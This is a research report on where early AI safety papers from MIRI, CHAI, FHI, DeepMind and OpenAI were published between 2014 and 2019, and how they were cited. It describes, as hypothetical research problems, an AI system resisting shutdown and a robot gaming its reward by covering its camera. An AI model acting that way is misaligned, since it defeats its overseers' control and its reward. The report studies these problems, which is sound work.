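# Where early AI safety papers were published and who cited them, 2014–2019

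## Which papers, venues and citations are being compared?

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems could do serious unintended harm and how to design them so that they do not. Between 2014 and 2019 it was a small field with little agreement on method. Some researchers proved theorems about perfectly rational agents that no one could build, while others trained neural networks on video games and recorded how the training went wrong. No published study has established whether mainstream machine learning took more notice of the experiments than of the theorems, or why.

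Much of the work came from five organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concentrated on mathematics. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of the University of Oxford. The other two, DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, were laboratories whose main business was building more capable AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI was founded at the end of 2015.

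Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of "transformative" AI, names CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors of technical papers. MIRI is not in that group, but Riedel and Deibel warn that its unconventional research and funding arrangements make its output hard to judge from their data. CHAI's *Research* page describes collaborations with other groups as "key to integrating our perspectives into mainstream AI research".

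### How machine learning publishes

In computer science, conference papers take precedence over journal articles, as *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) notes, whereas in most sciences the journal article is the finished product. The leading machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). "Mainstream venues" means the main tracks of these three.

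A main-track paper goes through full peer review, which most submissions fail. Authors submit a complete manuscript by a fixed deadline, and several reviewers score it, usually without knowing who wrote it. The authors then reply to the reviews, and a senior reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection.

Workshops are smaller meetings, typically a day long, that run alongside a conference. Their organisers pick papers on a narrower theme after a lighter review, and many keep those papers out of the formal proceedings so that authors can submit a fuller version elsewhere. A NeurIPS workshop paper is therefore not a NeurIPS paper, which is easy to miss in a publication list.

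arXiv, a free online repository, asks for less still. Its moderators check that a submission is scholarly and sits in a suitable category, but nobody referees it. Machine learning researchers routinely post papers there months before a conference accepts them, so a preprint may be on its way to a main track or may be something its authors never submitted anywhere. A technical report also skips outside review; the difference is that the authors' own organisation issues it. Riedel and Deibel draw the lines in the same places with other words. They reserve "conference paper" for work in peer-reviewed proceedings, file preprints under "manuscript", and use "white paper" for a document that an institution endorses without external review.

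Safety papers also went to four conferences outside the mainstream group:

- AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, covers the whole of AI, from planning, search and logic to language, vision and machine learning.
- IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, has much the same range.
- UAI, the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, takes work on reasoning and deciding with incomplete information, such as probabilistic models and causal inference.
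- AGI, the conference on artificial general intelligence, is much smaller. It takes work on machines with broad competence, including mathematical models of universal intelligence.

All four venues peer-review their main papers. UAI could arguably count as mainstream too, since many UAI authors also publish at NeurIPS and ICML. A looser definition that included it would raise some papers' mainstream citation counts.

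### Three types of research

Three papers on the same problem show how the types differ. Suppose an operator wants to switch off an AI system that is pursuing a goal. A system that can foresee the shutdown has a reason to prevent it, because it cannot reach its goal once it is off.

*Corrigibility* (2014), from MIRI, studies shutdown as a problem for an idealized rational agent and includes no learning algorithm. It looks for a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, under which the agent would neither resist shutdown nor try to cause it, and finds a fault in each candidate. The paper belongs to agent theory, which is mathematical or philosophical work on idealized reasoners, with topics such as decision theory, logical uncertainty and self-reference. MIRI called much of this work "agent foundations" or "highly reliable agent design".

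*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, puts the same worry in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Orseau and Armstrong ask whether repeated human interruptions distort what such a program learns. They prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already avoids this distortion, and that Sarsa, another algorithm in practical use, needs only a small change to avoid it. The paper belongs to ML-framed conceptual work, which consists of definitions, models, proofs and research agendas stated for learning systems, with experiments absent or secondary.

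*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small grid-shaped environments for testing safety, one of them with an off-switch. Researchers at DeepMind trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms in these environments and measured whether the agents behaved safely as well as whether they scored points. The paper is empirical because its main result comes from training or testing a learning system.

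Everitt, Lea and Hutter noticed the split in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). They linked what MIRI called corrigibility to what DeepMind called safe interruptibility, and contrasted MIRI's original agenda, on mathematical foundations, with later ones that tried to bring "lofty" problems down to machine learning. One of the foundational problems is that probability theory assumes a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such a reasoner would already know the 50th digit of π, so the theory can't be used to decide how to bet on that digit before calculating it.

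A typical later agenda is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe that paper's subject as open problems arising from possible accidents in machine learning systems. MIRI also wrote a machine learning agenda in 2016, so a paper's type cannot be inferred from its authors' employer alone.

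Sorting the papers into three types makes it possible to look at method and framing separately. ML-framed conceptual work uses broadly the same methods as agent theory but frames problems differently, and it shares its ML framing with empirical work, which uses different methods. A division into only theory and experiment would group *Safely Interruptible Agents* with *Corrigibility*. If papers in that group had few citations, it would be unclear whether readers were avoiding proofs or idealized agents.

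A fourth combination would be experiments on idealized agents. A few exist, but none of the papers compared here reports one. Everitt and colleagues mention that researchers have studied AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent, both empirically and theoretically.

Some papers could reasonably be placed in a different category. For example, *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) proposes that two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and it also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. It counts as conceptual here because the proposal and its analysis are the main contribution.

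### The comparison set

The examples and counts throughout this report come from the 24 papers below, eight of each type. The year listed for each paper is when its first public version appeared. For several MIRI papers, that version was a technical report that came out before the workshop paper or book chapter.

| Title | Year | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests | 2014 | Agent theory |
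| Corrigibility | 2014 | Agent theory |
| Toward Idealized Decision Theory | 2014 | Agent theory |
| Quantilizers | 2016 | Agent theory |
| A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem | 2016 | Agent theory |
| Logical Induction | 2016 | Agent theory |
| Functional Decision Theory | 2017 | Agent theory |
| Embedded Agency | 2019 | Agent theory |
| Safely Interruptible Agents | 2016 | ML-framed conceptual |
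| Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning | 2016 | ML-framed conceptual |
| Concrete Problems in AI Safety | 2016 | ML-framed conceptual |
| The Off-Switch Game | 2016 | ML-framed conceptual |
| Inverse Reward Design | 2017 | ML-framed conceptual |
| AI Safety via Debate | 2018 | ML-framed conceptual |
| Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling | 2018 | ML-framed conceptual |
| Risks from Learned Optimization | 2019 | ML-framed conceptual |
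| Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences | 2017 | Empirical |
| AI Safety Gridworlds | 2017 | Empirical |
| Trial without Error | 2017 | Empirical |
| Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari | 2018 | Empirical |
| Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts | 2018 | Empirical |
| Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability | 2018 | Empirical |
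| Preferences Implicit in the State of the World | 2019 | Empirical |
| Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences | 2019 | Empirical |

These papers were chosen for prominence and spread rather than at random, so they are useful as illustrations but not for estimating averages. Citations help make a paper well known, so choosing well-known papers partly selects for the citations this report studies. The set is also a small part of the output. Riedel and Deibel count 73 technical papers in traditional formats from safety organisations in 2019 alone. People also disagree about what counts as safety research, and a different definition would produce a different list.

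Two imbalances in the set affect any comparison. The agent-theory papers are on average about two years older than the empirical ones, so they have had more time to collect citations. And all eight agent-theory papers appear on MIRI's publication list, which has 55 entries for 2014 to 2019, as do *Safely Interruptible Agents* and *Risks from Learned Optimization*. If agent theory turns out to have few mainstream readers, the cause could be the type of research or something particular to MIRI, such as its reputation or publishing habits. These two explanations cannot be separated using these 24 papers alone.

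### What a citation count is

A citation is an entry in one document's reference list that points to another document. A citation count is the number of these entries that an index has found and matched to the right paper. It does not show why a paper was cited, since authors cite papers they build on, papers they dispute and papers they have barely read. Riedel and Deibel accept citations as, at best, "a measure of the amount of discussion about a paper", and think the amount of discussion is a poor guide to importance. The total also does not show who cited the paper, so citations from mainstream venues need to be counted separately.

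Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, the two free indexes most relevant here, cover different documents and match references in different ways. By its own description, Google Scholar includes peer-reviewed papers, theses, preprints, abstracts and technical reports, and groups versions of the same work together. Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues (2020) compared six indexes in *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI*. They pooled about 3.07 million citations to 2,515 highly cited documents from 2006 and checked which indexes had found each citation. Google Scholar had found 88 percent of them, followed by Microsoft Academic with 60 percent.

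An earlier study, *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018), traced 48 to 65 percent of the citations that only Google Scholar had found to non-journal sources such as theses, books, conference papers and unpublished manuscripts. An index restricted to journals would miss much of the discussion of a technical report. But Google Scholar does not share its database, and Riedel and Deibel, who scraped their counts from it, could not tell when the citations were made.

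The Allen Institute for AI runs Semantic Scholar and releases its data. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system works. It gathers records from more than 50 sources, including arXiv, publishers and a web crawler, and extracts the bibliography from each PDF. A trained model identifies versions of the same paper by grouping records with similar titles, then scoring each pair on title, abstract, authors and venue. The system then links each bibliography entry to a paper using a looser text match on title and authors. It also labels citations as background information, use of methods or comparison of results.

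Matching papers by title can produce errors when a paper has been renamed. MIRI first issued its Agent Foundations agenda as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests: A Technical Research Agenda". Within about a year, it also issued an annotated bibliography with the same main title and a different subtitle. An index could plausibly split the agenda's citations between its two titles, or count some of the bibliography's citations as the agenda's.

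The way an index handles versions of a paper can affect the paper's citation count more than anything else. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) gives the example of "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It had 206,819 citations in Google Scholar and 6,466 in OpenAlex, an open index that keeps preprints, conference papers and journal versions as separate records.

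Google Scholar does not always give the higher count. On 29 July 2023, Eger, Leiter and colleagues (2023) found 874 citations in Semantic Scholar for the paper on LLaMA, Meta's language model, and 710 in Google Scholar, which is 19 percent lower. For a much less cited paper, the counts were 14 and 9, a drop of 36 percent. Eger and colleagues presume that low counts are less certain.

The choice of citation index matters more for some comparisons than for others. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* finds that counts from Google Scholar, Scopus and Web of Science correlate strongly, and concludes that any reputable database should support similar conclusions. That is probably right for rankings across many papers, but it is less reassuring for comparisons between organisations, because the errors are larger for some organisations than for others. In *Who is leading in AI?* (2023),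 a study of industry research, Semantic Scholar's counts on 31 October 2023 averaged about 1.9 times OpenAlex's, but the ratio was 3.6 for DeepMind and 4.2 for OpenAI. Switching index could therefore widen or narrow the measured gap between an OpenAI paper and a MIRI paper without any change in how much either was read. A ratio between two papers' citation counts is meaningful only if both counts come from the same index on the same date.

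## Where did the theoretical papers appear?

About half of the work MIRI released between 2014 and 2019 appeared only as technical reports or preprints, and none of its agent theory was published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Other groups also did this kind of mathematics, but all eight agent-theory papers in the comparison set come from MIRI, and its publication list is detailed enough to count where its papers appeared.

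Many of the papers exist in several versions, so the table below counts each of the 55 items once, under the year heading MIRI gives it and at the most formal venue that any version reached. Journals and books rank highest, followed by conferences, workshops, arXiv, and MIRI's own reports and notes. Counting this way is generous to MIRI. An abridged version in a conference's proceedings counts as a conference paper, and a journal version counts even if it came out years later or MIRI's list still has it as forthcoming.

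| Year | Report or note | arXiv only | Workshop | AGI | UAI | NeurIPS | Other conference | Journal or book | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 17 |
| 2015 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| 2016 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 2017 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 2018 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2019 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
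| Total | 16 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 55 |

Reports, notes and preprints make up 27 of the 55 items, and conference papers of all kinds make up 11. Ten are journal articles or book chapters, but five of these, all from 2014, are on other subjects, including the ethics of AI and embryo selection. The remaining five are the Agent Foundations agenda, a paper on how machines could learn human values, and three papers on logic, decision theory and the theory of algorithms.

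Under a stricter rule that counts each paper by its first public version, the report count rises from 16 to 23 and the AGI count falls from four to one. No agent-theory paper on the list first appeared in a journal or a book.

MIRI numbered eight in-house reports in 2014, eleven in 2015 and two in 2016, and the list has none from 2017 to 2019. arXiv took their place, and seven of the 12 items from those three years appeared only as preprints there. Output also shrank. The 2019 row probably understates the work done, since MIRI announced near the end of 2018 that it would keep its research private by default, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. But the number of listed items had already fallen before that announcement, from 12 in 2016 to seven in 2017.

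The list puts two journal articles from 2014 and 2015 under 2013, when their first versions appeared, and the table leaves them out. The list also still labels *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of researchers' forecasts, as a preprint, although the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in 2018. These classifications affect the totals slightly, but none of the three papers is about agent theory.

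### How papers moved between venues

Seven of the 21 numbered reports later appeared at another venue. *The Value Learning Problem*, by Nate Soares, is typical in that it took years and received little outside review. According to MIRI's *Revisions* page, which logs substantial edits, the first version was a technical report from January 2015. Soares edited it in March 2016 and then presented it at an ethics workshop at IJCAI-16. In 2018 it was republished as a chapter in the book *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, where a reader who hadn't seen the earlier versions could mistake it for new work.

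*Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by Soares and Benya Fallenstein, began as a report in 2014 and went on arXiv in July 2015. An abridged, peer-reviewed version appeared at that year's AGI conference as "Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings", though people know the paper by its original title. A counterpossible is a question about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. An agent whose program fixes its choice faces such questions whenever it considers the options it won't take.

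The philosophy journals were even slower. Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein presented *Cheating Death in Damascus*, on a decision problem in which Death predicts where you will flee, at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in March 2017. They edited it for *The Journal of Philosophy* in November 2019, and the journal printed it in 2020 with the authors' names reversed. Andrew Critch posted a paper to arXiv in February 2016 on Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019 under a new title.

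Because of these delays, three papers that the table counts as journal articles were still preprints or workshop talks for most of 2014–2019. Anyone judging MIRI's record in 2017, for example, would have seen no journal version of them. MIRI gave a similar warning about its yearly figures in *2015 in review* (2016). Some papers published in 2015 were based on research from 2014 or earlier, while some results from 2015 came out in 2016 or were still unpublished.

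The delay between report and conference could also be short. Scott Garrabrant and several co-authors released *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* as a report in October 2015 and edited it for AGI-16 the following June. The paper is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Co-author Evan Lloyd presented it at the conference on behalf of a Los Angeles group affiliated with MIRI (MIRI, 2016).

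### The agent-theory papers in the comparison set

| Paper | First version of the paper | Most formal venue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests | Technical report, 2014 | Book chapter, 2017 |
| Corrigibility | Technical report, 2014 | AAAI-15 workshop |
| Toward Idealized Decision Theory | Technical report, 2014 | AGI-15, abridged |
| Quantilizers | AAAI-16 workshop paper | AAAI-16 workshop |
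| A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem | UAI 2016 paper | UAI 2016 |
| Logical Induction | arXiv, 2016 | arXiv |
| Functional Decision Theory | arXiv, 2017 | arXiv |
| Embedded Agency | arXiv, 2019 | arXiv |

Only one of the eight went through full main-track conference review. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Jan Leike of FHI with Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein of MIRI, is about agents that learn to predict one another while playing a game. Standard results show that such agents will learn to play well if each starts out giving some probability to the strategies the others really use, the "grain of truth". Finding a set of strategies rich enough to guarantee this is hard, because each agent's strategy depends on its beliefs about the others. MIRI said the solution settled a longstanding open problem in game theory. That claim would interest people well outside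 AI safety, and it may have helped the paper at UAI.

*Logical Induction* describes a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and refining them over time. MIRI regarded it as a breakthrough. Garrabrant and his four co-authors circulated a draft of a short version in August 2016, put the full paper on arXiv in September and revised it there three times, most recently in December 2017. MIRI's staff said in late 2016 that they were submitting it to journals, but the list has no journal version. The same five people did publish a separate paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, at the 2017 conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK). TARK is peer-reviewed and has a following in logic, economics and philosophy, but few machine learning researchers read its proceedings.

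None of the eight appeared in a mainstream venue. Of the rest of the agent theory on MIRI's list, only *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, at NeurIPS 2018. In it, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show that an observer can't work out what people want from their behaviour without assumptions about how they fall short of rationality, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. The paper is mathematical, but its subject is inverse reinforcement learning, the standard machine learning method for inferring goals from behaviour, so this report classes it as ML-framed conceptual work. One paper is weak evidence, but it suggests that a safety paper built on proofs could get into NeurIPS when the reviewers already worked on its problem.

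UAI also published theoretical work from outside MIRI. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016*, Leike won the Best Student Paper award there for a different paper, written with colleagues from DeepMind, the University of Alberta and the Australian National University. They proved that Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis about its surroundings at random according to its beliefs and acts on it for a while, eventually performs as well as possible across a very broad class of environments. Anyone who counts UAI as mainstream would reclassify *Grain of Truth* and this paper as mainstream publications.

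The list doesn't include rejected submissions, so the absence of papers from the main tracks of mainstream conferences could mean that reviewers rejected agent theory papers or that researchers seldom submitted them. In late 2016, MIRI's staff said they planned to publish more results in top venues like UAI, but the list has no UAI papers after 2016.

### A dispute over MIRI's output

In 2018 people argued about this publication record on the web forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good and whose donors fund much of AI safety. A $3.75 million grant to MIRI prompted the argument. The funder had justified the grant mainly by one anonymous expert's high opinion of *Logical Induction*. A philosopher of science objected that MIRI had published no journal article since 2015 and nothing in the proceedings of a prestigious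 AI conference. She then corrected herself, saying she had found none from 2017 but five conference papers from 2016, though perhaps not all of them were real proceedings papers.

A former critic of MIRI defended it by saying that computer scientists prefer conference papers, and pointed to its two papers at UAI 2016 and one at TARK. He had once roughly compared MIRI with Norwegian computer scientists, who seemed to produce about 0.5 to 1 paper per person per year, and thought its output of peer-reviewed technical work was about the same. Another participant said the comparison missed the point, because MIRI existed partly to free researchers from the pressure to publish.

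Judging by MIRI's list, the philosopher's claim about journals was true when she made it, because the later journal versions of papers from 2016 and 2017 didn't exist yet. Her first claim about conferences was wrong if UAI counts as prestigious, and most people in the field would say it does. Her correction was nearly right. Under 2016, the list describes exactly five papers as presented at a meeting. Three of them were at an AAAI workshop, so her doubts about their status were fair. For 2017, she missed the TARK paper, and said in reply that she hadn't seen it on MIRI's website. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, one of the two UAI papers, is a weak example for the defence because neither author was a MIRI employee. MIRI could claim it only through Armstrong, who held the looser title of research associate.

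The productivity figure is harder to test because the list has no headcount. But MIRI named its 2014 research team as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares when it announced *Corrigibility*. Under that year's heading, they have one conference paper and two workshop papers, some written with outsiders. That is a third of a paper per person, or one each if workshop papers count. For 2015 to 2017, the list has eight conference papers, excluding *Safely Interruptible Agents*, or a little under three a year. At the Norwegian rate, three to five researchers would produce that many.

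The claim is plausible for a small team if AGI papers and abridged versions count as full publications, but it has little bearing on the philosopher's complaint. She was asking whether MIRI's papers had passed the most demanding reviews, and a group can publish at a normal rate for years without ever submitting to NeurIPS.

### From papers to forum posts

By 2015 much of the theory was coming out as forum posts, which no publication list would count. MIRI's researchers and their collaborators posted on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes as a website meant to foster collaboration among alignment researchers ("alignment" means making an AI system's goals match what people want). MIRI announced new posts alongside new papers in its newsletters. One issue from 2015 listed the Benford paper with two posts,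 one of them a mathematical result about quantilizers, agents that choose at random from among their better options instead of always taking the best. In November 2016 MIRI (2016) listed three forum items under research updates, including a theorem about logical inductors, and no new papers. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) cites posts by Taylor and Ryan Carey on online learning as examples of the year's research.

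The Alignment Forum replaced this site in 2018. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post to it directly. By then the order of publication had reversed, as with *Embedded Agency*, which is about the difficulties of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Abram Demski and Garrabrant first presented the material as slides and blog posts in 2018, and the arXiv paper followed in February 2019.

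Forums suited this research in some ways. A two-page result doesn't fit naturally at a conference, and on a forum the few dozen people able to judge it could reply within days. But outsiders had little reason to look there. Even a sympathetic yearly survey, *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, covered published articles "at the expense of" blog posts, because there was too much to read otherwise.

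The best measurement of the split comes from *Understanding AI alignment research*, by Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022). They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv. They used a language model called SPECTER to turn each title and abstract into 768 numbers, so that texts on related subjects got similar numbers. For the many posts without an abstract, they used the opening paragraphs. They then sorted the texts into five groups with k-means, an algorithm that divides points by closeness into however many groups the user chooses.

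Kirchner and colleagues named each group after looking at who wrote most in it. The largest, "alignment foundations", is the nearest match to agent theory, and its most prolific authors are Armstrong, Garrabrant and Demski. They class this group as theoretical, along with "value alignment" and "AI governance", and work in all three appeared mostly on the forum. Work in the two applied groups appeared mostly on arXiv. One of these, "agent alignment", covers systems that act in an environment and usually learn by reinforcement. Its leading authors include Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, all Berkeley professors who publish regularly at mainstream conferences.

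The author counts show roughly how much a publication list leaves out. Garrabrant has 95 articles in the foundations group alone, compared with nine items on MIRI's list for 2014 to 2019. Demski has 94 articles, compared with three items. These ratios exaggerate the gap because posts are shorter than papers and Kirchner and colleagues' data run for two more years, but those differences hardly account for all of it.

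Kirchner and colleagues' study is only indirect evidence for the years up to 2019. They downloaded the posts in March 2022 from a forum that opened in 2018, and the number of articles per year grew from under 20 in 2017 to more than 400, so most of the sample must come from after 2019. Their clustering also left out papers that were never on arXiv, which would exclude most of MIRI's technical reports.

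The totals for the two platforms are an even weaker measure of how much research went to each. The arXiv sample started from Riedel and Deibel's 2020 catalogue and thins out sharply after 2019. Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier to find papers they had missed, and it identified another 4,621 in arXiv's artificial intelligence section, which would put arXiv well ahead of the forum. The five groups kept their structure after these papers were added. However, the group sizes Kirchner and colleagues report add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the number of posts and papers they started with, so those sizes are best treated as approximate.

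Some of the separation between groups could also come from style, because SPECTER's output depends on a text's wording as well as its subject, and the chatty opening of a forum post is worded differently from an abstract. In that case, the forum would look more theoretical than it was. Kirchner and colleagues did find that posts and papers tend to occupy different regions, with a gradual transition between them. But style can't explain why formal papers become less frequent in MIRI's publication list after 2016, while MIRI was already presenting forum posts as research results in its newsletters and yearly reviews.

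## Where did the work on learning systems appear?

Five of the 16 papers on learning systems in the comparison set appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Seven appeared only on arXiv, and three of those are empirical. The table gives the most formal venue for each paper.

| Paper | Type | Most formal venue |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning | ML-framed conceptual | NIPS 2016 |
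| Inverse Reward Design | ML-framed conceptual | NIPS 2017 |
| Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences | Empirical | NIPS 2017 |
| Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari | Empirical | NeurIPS 2018 |
| Preferences Implicit in the State of the World | Empirical | ICLR 2019 |
| Safely Interruptible Agents | ML-framed conceptual | UAI 2016 |
| The Off-Switch Game | ML-framed conceptual | IJCAI 2017 |
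| Trial without Error | Empirical | AAMAS 2018, extended abstract |
| Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability | Empirical | IJCAI 2019 workshop |
| Concrete Problems in AI Safety | ML-framed conceptual | arXiv |
| AI Safety via Debate | ML-framed conceptual | arXiv |
| Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling | ML-framed conceptual | arXiv |
| Risks from Learned Optimization | ML-framed conceptual | arXiv |
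| AI Safety Gridworlds | Empirical | arXiv |
| Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts | Empirical | arXiv |
| Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences | Empirical | arXiv |

*Trial without Error* appeared at AAMAS, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, a peer-reviewed conference outside the mainstream group. AAMAS printed only a three-page abstract, but the full paper is on arXiv. In it, people watch a program learn Atari games and block its catastrophic moves until a trained classifier can take over the blocking. *Penalizing Side Effects* went on arXiv in June 2018 under another title, "Measuring and Avoiding Side Effects Using Relative Reachability", so its citations may be split between two records, as with MIRI's renamed agenda.

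### Did experiments go to conferences and theory to preprints?

The list below groups all 24 papers by type and includes the agent theory for comparison.

| Type | Mainstream main track | Other conference | Workshop only | Book chapter | arXiv only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent theory | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| ML-framed conceptual | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Empirical | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Empirical work has one more main-track paper than conceptual work. But if the AAMAS abstract doesn't count as a full paper, conceptual work has four full conference papers and empirical work has three. With eight papers in each group, neither difference means much.

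The wider gap is between agent theory, which had none of the five main-track papers, and everything else. With only 24 papers in the set, even that gap could be luck. If the five main-track places were assigned at random, all five would go to papers on other subjects about one time in ten. Luck is a less likely explanation given MIRI's longer publication list, which also has no agent theory at a mainstream venue.

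Both conceptual papers that got into NIPS included small experiments, but NIPS also took safety papers that consisted mainly of proofs. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a report on that year's conference, describes two of these. One, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh, is about inferring the preferences a person holds across many tasks. Amin and his co-authors prove a limit on how many mistakes the learning agent makes if it can choose its own tasks, and show that no such limit exists if it can't.

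The other, by El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues, extends *Safely Interruptible Agents* to groups of agents. An agent with no incentive to avoid being interrupted may still have an incentive to stop people interrupting another agent. For example, a self-driving car loses time whenever someone halts the car in front of it.

A paper on the shutdown problem for idealized agents appeared at an AAAI workshop in 2015. Papers on the problem for learning algorithms followed at UAI in 2016 and NIPS in 2017. All three are mathematical, but they had different authors and addressed different specific questions, so comparing them can't isolate how the focus on learning algorithms affected where they were published. Still, the UAI and NIPS papers, like the *Occam's Razor* paper at NeurIPS 2018, are evidence against the idea that mainstream reviewers objected to mathematics as such.

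Format is probably why some of the seven papers are preprints. *Concrete Problems*, *AI Safety via Debate* and *Scalable Agent Alignment* mostly propose research for others to do, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* is a benchmark. The main conferences had no obvious place for either kind of paper. NeurIPS didn't open a track for datasets and benchmarks until 2021, and ICML didn't open one for position papers until 2024. MIRI's machine learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), had the same problem. It surveyed eight research areas, and MIRI published it as a report.

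That explanation doesn't cover *Supervising Strong Learners* or *Fine-Tuning Language Models*, both ordinary experimental papers from OpenAI. The researchers' employers may matter. Researchers at industrial laboratories led ten of the 16 papers, and six of those ten stayed on arXiv. All four papers from the Berkeley group around CHAI went through full review at a conference. Doctoral students and professors need peer-reviewed papers for their careers, whereas a well-known laboratory can get readers for a preprint by announcing it. This is a guess from a few papers, but it fits them better than a split between theory and experiment.

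### Four papers that other researchers could use

Two of the four papers below appeared at NIPS and two only on arXiv. Each contained something other researchers could use, whether or not they shared the authors' worries about advanced AI.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on, and the robot has to infer it from what the human does. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches an expert who acts as if unobserved. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, illustrates the new model with a human who shows the robot how to make coffee and may work less efficiently in order to teach it.

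The model was useful because it defined the game precisely enough for other people to alter it or solve it faster. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a known type of planning problem, in which one decision-maker acts on incomplete information. *The Off-Switch Game* is a variant in which the robot can act, shut itself down or let the human decide. CHAI lists a 2018 ICML paper with a more efficient method for solving the original game.

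*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* supplied a list. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

- Avoiding side effects: the robot shouldn't knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Avoiding reward hacking: if its reward depends on seeing no mess, it shouldn't cover its camera.
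- Scalable oversight: it has to learn what counts as rubbish without asking about every object.
- Safe exploration: it can experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

A student could start on one of these problems without accepting any view about superintelligence, and Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments for each. Other researchers soon used the same headings. In December 2016, Krakovna described a paper on learning from limited human feedback as work on "the scalable oversight problem".

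*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, supplied a training method. A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each moment of behaviour a score. If the scores in the two clips add up to *A* and *B*, the model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

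e^A / (e^A + e^B).

When two clips have equal total scores, the predicted chance that the person will choose either one is 50 percent, and a one-point lead raises a clip's chance to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the person's choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, the program learns by reinforcement to earn high scores, and the person compares more clips as its behaviour changes.

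With this method, people could teach a program things they could recognise but not demonstrate or write as a formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Two later papers in the comparison set build directly on the method. The Atari paper combines it with demonstrations, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models* applies it to text.

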